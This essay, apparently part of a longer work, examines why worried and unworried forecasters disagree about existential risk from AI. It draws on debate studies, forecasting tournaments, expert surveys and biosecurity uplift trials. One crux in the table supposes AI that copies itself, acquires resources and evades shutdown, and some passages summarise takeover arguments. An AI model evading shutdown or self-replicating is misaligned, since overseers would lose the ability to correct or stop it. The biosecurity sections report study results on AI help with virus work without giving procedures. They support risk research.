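The Forecasting Research Institute ran a stronger test in April and May 2023, giving both sides plenty of time to make their case. In its tournament the year before, AI experts had thought extinction from AI much more likely than had the superforecasters, generalists whose short-term forecasts had proved accurate, and neither group had persuaded the other. Scott Alexander and other readers suspected that many participants had never properly engaged with the arguments.

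*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a longer debate for which the institute recruited 22 people. The 11 unworried participants, nine superforecasters and two subject experts, had all put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew about AI. The institute found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the human population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

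For eight weeks the participants wrote forecasts and argued about them on a private forum. Every two weeks each of them also had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The typical unworried participant spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried one spent 31.

The unworried group's median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The worried group's median was therefore 250 times the unworried group's at the start and still about 170 times at the end. Even this small convergence owed little to the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a better understanding of a point relevant to the argument, how often other species had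 died out after humans appeared.

Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main obstacle. In a survey at the end, the two groups gave similar lists of the best arguments on each side. For the unworried side, both listed the arguments that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for alarm is mostly theoretical. For the worried side, both listed the arguments that AI is advancing quickly, that nobody knows how to make it reliably pursue human aims, and that competition discourages caution. Some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and a person can repeat an argument accurately without grasping why others find it persuasive.

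The test was also uneven, because the organisers gave the unworried group essays on why AI might be dangerous and three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk, but gave the worried group no comparable course on the obstacles that might prevent a disaster. The debate is therefore fairly good evidence that the unworried participants were not calm merely because nobody had explained the danger to them, but weaker evidence about whether the worried participants had overlooked those obstacles.

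Small shifts in belief are common when scholars work with their critics. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations said somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

The institute published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. There seems to be no later survey of the 22 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a separate panel, so it can't show whether the debaters have since changed their minds.

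### The search for a question that would settle it

Much of the debate was a search for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view on the matter in dispute. The participants and organisers thought of about 250, nearly all of which events would settle by 2030. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. Those answers determine the estimate if the event does not happen, because the two cases have to average out to the person's current view:

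P(catastrophe) = P(crux) × P(catastrophe | crux) + [1 − P(crux)] × P(catastrophe | no crux)

A good crux has a reasonable chance of happening and would change a participant's estimate substantially if it did. Suppose a worried participant's estimate is 25%, and she thinks there is a 20% chance of an event that would lower it to 6.2%. Her estimate if the event does not happen must then be 29.7%, since 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% is 25%. Rosenberg and colleagues give this as an example of how much a typical worried participant could learn from her own best question. Learning the answer would remove only about 5% of her uncertainty.

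The table shows group medians for some of the events. Without any of these conditions, the medians were about 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of it: worried | Risk if it happens: worried | Chance of it: unworried | Risk if it happens: unworried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
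| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Experts agree on a solution in principle to the problem of controlling AI's goals | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| At least two major powers declare war on each other, for a year or more | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

The event in the top row was among the best for bringing the sides together. It would count as having happened only if METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation reached that conclusion about the most advanced AI models. An unworried participant would become more worried if it happened, and a worried one would become somewhat less worried if it had not happened by 2030. Knowing whether it happened would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about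 5%.

That figure is compatible with open minds, because someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently expect to be much more worried later. If she thought she had more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1%, her estimate today would already have to be above 0.1%. For example, a participant at 0.1% might give the event in the top row a 1% chance and plan to raise her estimate to 1% if it happened. She will almost certainly see no such event, and her estimate will then slip from 0.10% to 0.09%. Both sides expect events to match their current forecasts, so neither expects to change its estimate much.

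Most milestones in AI capability made little difference to either group's estimates. On learning that AI could solve novel mathematics problems, the typical unworried participant would have raised their estimate from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the typical worried participant would have become slightly less worried. The rapid progress since 2023 may therefore not have brought the views of people like these closer together.

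### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, the loss of half the population, or a steep fall in human well-being in that time. The unworried group's median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Both groups also expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88%.

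The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the unworried group expected this in 2450. Many of the people who gave catastrophe a tiny probability therefore expected the danger to develop slowly, with centuries to notice problems and respond, rather than dismissing it. One of them said that people on his side considered a 1% risk high.

The agreement is limited, because a fall in well-being is a much broader outcome than extinction and nobody has shown any skill at forecasting a thousand years ahead. The worried group's median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100 was 32%, and the unworried group's was 1%, so their dispute about this century isn't merely over whether a few people would survive.

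The groups also differed over what counts as evidence. Worried participants were more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while unworried ones wanted to see an AI do something dangerous. An agreed solution in principle would reduce the worried group's median from 25% to 2% and leave the unworried group's unchanged (fourth row of the table). People who differ in this way can understand the same argument equally well and still reach different estimates.

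The disagreement may be smaller where there is more to observe. In the online discussion *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the institute's chief executive reported that superforecasters and subject experts had so far been "relatively aligned" on the use of AI for biological and cyber attacks. Researchers can test how much an AI helps with steps in such attacks, but they can't test a takeover by a system that does not yet exist.

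### Where opposing arguments part ways

A debate with 22 participants might miss much of what divides the wider set of public figures in this dispute. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined episodes from 2018 to 2026 of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews. They used AI language models to break down each guest's reasoning about AI into a conclusion and its premises. They sorted the premises into present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. They then used the models to compare each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one and find incompatible premises.

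In 7,526 of 9,182 pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other. Koçak and colleagues focused on root disagreements, those that did not follow from another disagreement. Claims about causes made up 40.1% of these and forecasts 25.7%. Claims about present facts made up 19.0%, compared with the 38.6% expected from how often the speakers mentioned them. Values made up 11.1%, also less than expected.

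Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has put the chance of catastrophe below 1%, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has put it at 99%. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and they broadly agree about what AI can do now, but they differ over how quickly capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, and thinks personal AI assistants will block attempts at manipulation much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligent system to a perpetual motion machine, because it would need extremely complex software that never contained a fault.

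These results are weaker evidence than they seem against the idea that the two sides have different information. The method records a factual disagreement only when two people make incompatible claims about the same thing. LeCun points out that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy assumes that nobody has ever kept a complex program free of faults indefinitely. Both claims could be true, and neither man has to deny the other's to make his case. The method would also record very little factual disagreement between two people who each knew only a different half of the relevant facts.

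The guests' omissions are a more direct sign of WYSIATI. In the study, 76% of all the conclusions about AI, including Yampolskiy's claim about fault-free software, depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers stated about 91% of their facts but left about a third of their causal claims unstated, and the two sides clashed most over causal claims. Listeners find it hard to challenge an unstated step, and the speaker may not have noticed taking it.

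Language models reconstructed the unstated premises, so some may not match what the speaker had in mind. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked. The podcast's guests are not a random sample of experts, and the two arguments in a pair could come from interviews several years apart, during which the facts about AI had changed. Still, the debate among the 22 participants had a similar result. Koçak and colleagues read both studies as evidence that people disagree about AI risk mainly because they expect different things to happen, and much less because their values differ.

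### Four explanations for the dispute

Missing information explains some of the disagreement. It probably matters a good deal among people new to the subject, whose views moved furthest at Harvard. Among people who have studied it for weeks or years, the debate largely rules out the simplest version of this explanation, that one side has never heard the other's arguments. A difference in knowledge that is hard to put into words is harder to rule out. Years of watching software projects fail, or AI systems improve faster than expected, may affect a person's judgement in ways they cannot explain on a video call.

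Neither side has all the relevant facts, and two people who know everything that is known can still make different assumptions about the rest. Asking participants to state the opposing case resembled Enke's hint, but his participants could calculate the hidden numbers, while nobody can calculate the obstacles and dangers of a future technology.

Another explanation is that the two sides began with different priors, the probabilities they held before considering the evidence under discussion. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that two people must have identical estimates if they reason perfectly by Bayes' rule, start from the same prior, and know each other's current estimates and that both are rational. Lasting disagreement therefore means that at least one of these conditions fails, and many philosophers doubt that people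 share the same priors.

A prior can have a very large effect. Suppose two people learn something that is five times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a world that is not. Someone who began at 0.1% should move to 0.5%, and someone who began at 20% should move to 56%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they are now further apart in percentage points. To bring the first person up to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 250 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, and few arguments about the future are that strong.

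The debaters' priors seem to have come from different comparisons. Unworried participants started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Worried participants started from the observation that when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived somewhere, other large mammals often went extinct. Different priors fit the results better than a simple lack of information does, but they don't fully explain them. If the groups differed only in their priors, the same news would move both in the same direction. In the spring of 2023, six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, while five unworried participants raised theirs and four lowered them. With so few people this could be chance, but they may also have disagreed about what the news meant. The priors may themselves reflect different information acquired long before the debate, if one person's came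 from decades of failed predictions and another's from natural history.

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to reach the conclusion one wants, and each side can easily suspect the other of it. An engineer at an AI company may not want to believe that her work is dangerous, and a researcher whose career depends on AI risk may not want to believe that the risk is small. Rosenberg and colleagues mention the possibility, but neither they, Field, nor Koçak and colleagues measured anyone's motives. Several worried participants in the debate became calmer when governments responded better than they had expected, which is mild evidence against motivated reasoning.

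Failure to change one's mind is also a poor test for motivated reasoning. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports large and lasting reductions in belief after an AI presented believers with facts chosen for each of them. Many psychologists had thought that people believed in conspiracy theories because they wanted to, and so would not respond to evidence. But conspiracy theories usually include claims that someone can check. The people debating AI risk had few such claims to correct, so they could have been just as open to evidence and still not have changed their minds.

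The evidence for social influence is better. Of the questions due to be settled by 2030, the one that mattered most to each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of the five named safety researchers halved their estimates, the worried group's median would fall from 25% to 6%, while the unworried group's would not change. The unworried group's median would rise to 1% if superforecasters became more worried. Participants may just have wanted to agree with their peers, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that they trusted those peers to change their minds only for a good reason.

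Deferring to well-informed colleagues is often sensible, but it can hide how little evidence a group has, because colleagues who have all read the same essay may agree for the same reason Kauk's language models do. Some of the worried participants came from a network of people who knew one another's work, and most of the unworried ones belonged to another small community with its own habits of thought. Personality may also have contributed. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the unworried participants spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, and some early readers of its report guessed that the worried ones might be more open to new experiences.

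Different priors and standards of evidence best explain the eight-week debate, and deference to peers helps those differences persist. Missing information better explains why newcomers change their views so easily. There is little evidence for or against motivated reasoning, although it is probably the explanation opponents give most readily.

### Why a biased opponent may still be right

A worried observer can point out that many unworried experts know little about instrumental convergence, and an unworried observer can reply that worried experts know slightly less about machine learning than unworried ones do. Both may be right about these gaps in knowledge, but they can't both be right about the size of the risk. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe depends on the technology and what people do with it, not on how anyone came to believe that it will.

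One-sided evidence does not always make people less accurate, as Brenner and colleagues found when students read only the defendant's arguments. An unworried observer who has never heard of instrumental convergence might still have the right estimate if engineers find a simple way to prevent it. A worried observer who knows little about machine learning might also be right if the technical details don't affect the risk.

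Bias makes a person's opinion weaker evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous, and then a critic warns that it is. If the critic would warn about 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones, the listener's estimate should rise to 50% by Bayes' rule. If the critic is an alarmist who would also warn about 60% of safe systems, it should rise only to 14%. If he is equally likely to warn about safe and dangerous systems, it should stay at 10%. Learning that the critic is an alarmist can therefore cancel the effect of his warning, but it gives the listener no reason to lower the estimate below 10%.

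A listener can check an observer's arguments without trusting him. If he points to a flaw in the shutdown procedure, an engineer can look for it. An observer who thinks an opponent has overlooked a fact can go beyond calling him biased by naming the fact, showing that it is true, and working out how far and in which direction it should move his estimate.

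## What resolved forecasts say about each side's omissions

Outcomes can show what a forecaster overlooked without anyone having to trust her opponents. Unworried forecasters who have missed ways for AI to become dangerous should repeatedly predict too little progress or harm, while worried forecasters who have missed obstacles should repeatedly predict too much. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction this way, but forecasters have also answered many smaller questions about AI and the harm it might do, and some of those questions have now been resolved.

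### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, before the institute's eight-week debate. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and disease. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. These figures cover all causes, and each group contained both worried and unworried people, so the groups correspond only roughly to the two sides of the AI dispute.

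By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three were about scores on standard tests of language models, and the fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

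| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. If the four results had been independent, multiplying the probabilities would make them about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four. If they amounted to a single surprise, the Olympiad question alone might be a fairer test of the two groups, and its ratio is less than four.

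An earlier experiment makes bad luck a less convincing explanation. Between 2021 and 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and that the true results fell at the far end of the range they had thought possible. Machine-learning researchers did better in the second year, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. Giving too narrow a range, and doing so again after the first results came in, looks much more like a failure to allow for what one doesn't know than missing the scores does. Missing them doesn't prove bias, since nobody could have known them in advance.

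On the tournament's climate questions, forecasters made the opposite error and expected clean technology to advance faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high.

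The experts predicted faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Technology exceeded expectations on the Olympiad but fell short of them on hydrogen, so it does not consistently do either. Using either record to correct a forecast of AI harm therefore requires a reason to think that harm is more like a test score than a carbon-capture plant, or the reverse.

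### Accuracy and views on extinction

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

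The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that ignores possible disasters will have an excellent record until one occurs. Good average accuracy can also hide mistakes on the questions that matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved forecasts, which were generally well calibrated but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

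Forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions had a correlation close to zero with their estimates of each of the risks by 2100. Neither worried nor unworried observers can therefore cite the tournament as evidence that better forecasters agree with them. Accuracy and worry may still be related, because thirty-eight questions measure a person's skill only roughly, and rough measurement tends to hide a real correlation.

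### What forecasters expect now

The institute has since set up a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its regular surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers to questions about serious harm, collected between May 19 and June 10, 2026.

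One question was about the chance that, before the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters gave lower estimates of extinction in 2022, but here their median was the highest. The forecasters thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower, though it appears in many of the best-known stories about AI catastrophe.

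Another question concerned a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The panel considered two scenarios for 2030. In the scenario with slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the one with rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians were as follows.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
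|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller accidents would alarm governments into acting before a very large one could happen. This dispute about unlisted safeguards was partly tested almost at once. Experts and superforecasters had given a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count as such a restriction because the models had already been released. Someone who looked only at the resolved question would therefore miss the kind of government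 response that unworried observers expect.

### A survey with much higher numbers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, seems far more alarming. The researchers questioned 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025, showing them one another's answers and reasons between rounds. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome over the next five years if organisations took no new precautions. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, both fell to 12%, and no risk fell below 5%.

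These figures are many times the panel's estimates for 2030, but much of the gap comes from this survey's definition of "catastrophic", which included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to something like democracy or privacy. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions", though a cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion and killed nobody would also have qualified. The 2022 tournament set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues note that its estimates of such events by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

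The panel's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion is a closer match, since the same financial loss would satisfy both definitions. Its experts thought that if such an event happened by 2050, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035. Combining their medians gives roughly 0.62 × 0.5, or 31%, by 2035. That no longer looks far from 21% by 2030, although 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million.

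The choice of experts may account for some of the remaining difference. Of the people whose invitations the researchers could track, about 20% completed the survey. Others volunteered, and respondents rated only the risks they specialised in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than most.

The form of the question may have mattered too. Participants divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, so an even split would have given catastrophe 20%. The tendency towards equal shares that Fox and Clemen described could have raised the lowest estimates considerably. Someone who gave the even split a weight of 0.3 would put catastrophe at 6% even if their evidence pointed to no chance of it. Nobody has tested whether this happened, and the experts did distinguish between risks and between scenarios. But the finding that all 24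 risks exceed 5% is less reliable than the ranking of the risks.

Readers also cannot simply combine the 24 figures into a total, because several categories overlap and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe would occur.

### Why faster progress need not mean more harm

A worried observer might argue that forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities must also have underestimated its dangers. The panel's answers show how far this argument goes. Suppose that slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities, and that an expert accepts the medians of 2% and 10% for a catastrophe by 2100. If she gives rapid progress a 10% chance, her overall estimate is

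0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%

If the surprises of recent years raise her chance of rapid progress to 60%, her estimate becomes

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%

She was badly wrong about progress, and correcting the mistake more than doubles her estimate of catastrophe. But learning more about the speed of progress can't raise it above 10%. To go higher, she would have to learn more about what happens once AI is powerful, such as how well developers can control it, who can obtain it and how quickly defenders respond. Someone who thinks catastrophe is equally unlikely in both worlds would have no reason to change their estimate.

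She could also have been wrong about the 10%. If capable systems arrive early, her estimate for the rapid world should fall if people cope with them better than expected and rise if the systems nearly cause disasters. Scores on mathematics tests can't distinguish between these outcomes, so a fair test of the two sides needs forecasts of events closer to actual harm.

### Epidemics and a test that AI passed early

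The clearest attempt to connect an AI capability to a particular harm is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025). In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

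Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, according to tests the institute ran with SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent dangerous epidemics. METR (2026) adds that o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities.

Taken at face value, this means the participants' estimates should have increased fivefold within months. The capability arrived at least five years earlier than forecast, an error in the direction worried observers would expect. But the forecast of harm has not resolved, and the fivefold increase was only a judgement about what passing the test would mean.

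That judgement is open to doubt, because the same experts gave a median of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. A high score on a written test therefore seemed at least as dangerous to them as a large increase in what ordinary people could do in practice. They may have thought the test implied more help for skilled attackers, or the difference may be noise, since only 46 experts took part. They may also have vividly imagined an AI virologist and supplied the missing details themselves.

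They also expected safeguards to reduce the risk substantially. If half of non-experts could make the virus, their median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% when AI companies prevented users from getting round their models' restrictions and the law required synthetic DNA companies to check their customers and orders. An estimate could therefore be three times too high if it accounts for the AI but omits these measures, or three times too low if it assumes them when nobody has adopted them.

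### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A randomised trial in the summer of 2025 tested part of the missing link between knowledge and practical ability by measuring whether language models help novices do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading language models without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. They received goals but no instructions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease.

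Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but so few people succeeded that the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

There were also signs of a modest benefit from AI. In the cell task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, though the plausible range included no effect.

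The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict these results before anyone outside the trial knew them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) gives the median predictions for completing all three tasks.

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
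| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected about 21 of the 77 people with AI to succeed, but only four did. This time the error was in the direction unworried observers would expect. The superforecasters, whose forecasts of test scores had been the least accurate, came closest, and the virologists were furthest off. The groups were small, so this order could be partly luck.

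The virologists' main mistake was to greatly overestimate what novices could do with the internet alone. They expected AI to improve on that by only a third. Perhaps people who have worked in a laboratory for years no longer notice the many small skills that a beginner lacks. The forecasters as a whole expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the trial's confidence interval, so the trial can't rule it out. The trial is much stronger evidence that forecasters overlooked how hard the work is than that AI doesn't help.

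Parry and colleagues later told the forecasters what had happened and asked again about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It rose to only 0.7% when the forecasters were asked to suppose that a future trial had found AI increasing success from 5% to 25%, so they regarded novices' laboratory skill as one obstacle among several.

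The institute collected that starting figure of 0.3% after o3 had passed the virology test, which earlier forecasters had predicted would raise the risk to 1.5%. The fivefold jump did not appear in the new forecasts, although the comparison is imperfect because different people answered and the definition of the outbreak was slightly broader. Either the new group thought the test meant less than the earlier group did, or they failed to take it into account.

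### Results since the trial

Later work has weakened the most reassuring interpretation of the trial. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), from SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI models. They report that the models often gave wrong advice, including the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to assemble them. Models from 2026 are more accurate. Participants in 2025 were therefore held back partly by the AI's errors, which developers have been correcting, and not only by a lack of hands-on skill.

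*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, shows how much the answer depends on the task. In one study of biological work done entirely on computers, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The review also cites evidence that current models can accurately guide someone through recovering live poliovirus from commercially made DNA. Accurate guidance removes one cause of failure, but this evidence does not show how many beginners could follow it.

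Another laboratory trial would be the best way to find out. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a smaller exercise in which novices used the developer's AI to write plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Nobody carried out the plans, so the exercise did not test practical skill, and Reflection's laboratory trials of more capable models were still at an early stage. The forecasters who had seen the 2025 results expected only 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected if they attributed the first result to the novices' lack of manual skill when bad advice caused much of the trouble.

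Even a convincing trial with novices would cover only some of the people who might cause an epidemic. A trained biologist needs less help and is better able to notice when an AI is wrong. The 2025 trial can't show whether she would gain a great deal from a model that does little for a beginner, or hardly anything because she already has the skills.

### Ten quiet years

Each year that has passed without an AI catastrophe is evidence for the unworried view, as its holders sometimes argue, but it is weak evidence if the yearly risk is small. The shuttle's 24 safe flights were weak evidence for the same reason. If the years are independent, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99^10, or about 90%, at a yearly risk of 1%, and about 99% at a yearly risk of 0.1%. A decade without a catastrophe is therefore likely at either rate and would not prove either wrong. Someone who began by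 thinking the two rates equally likely would end that decade giving the higher one a probability of 48%.

A risk of 1% a year is still enormous, because it gives a catastrophe a better than even chance within 69 years. Yet it would take almost 300 years without a catastrophe to reject that rate at the usual 5% significance level. The epidemic forecasts are also hard to test. The probability of ten years without a human-caused epidemic is 97% at a yearly risk of 0.3% and 86% at 1.5%, so the absence of one until 2035 would barely help to decide whether AI had multiplied the risk by five.

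The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same. Many worried observers expect the danger to come from systems more capable than any that exist yet. Both they and unworried observers would have predicted no catastrophe so far, so the absence of one favours neither view. The quiet years also don't support a worried observer who calls them lucky, since those years slightly favour the lower estimate.

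Forecasts of smaller harms can be checked sooner. The panel's experts gave a 62% chance of an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and thought half of that chance fell before 2035. If 2035 passes without one, their figure for the remaining years should drop to 0.31 / 0.69, or about 45%. Forecasts of cybercrime losses can be checked even earlier. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in such losses to the FBI in 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts expected $35 billion in 2028 if AI progressed slowly and $50 billion if it progressed rapidly. If progress is rapid and losses stay near $35 billion, forecasters will have overlooked some defence against ordinary crime, though that defence might not protect against an AI that developers can't control.
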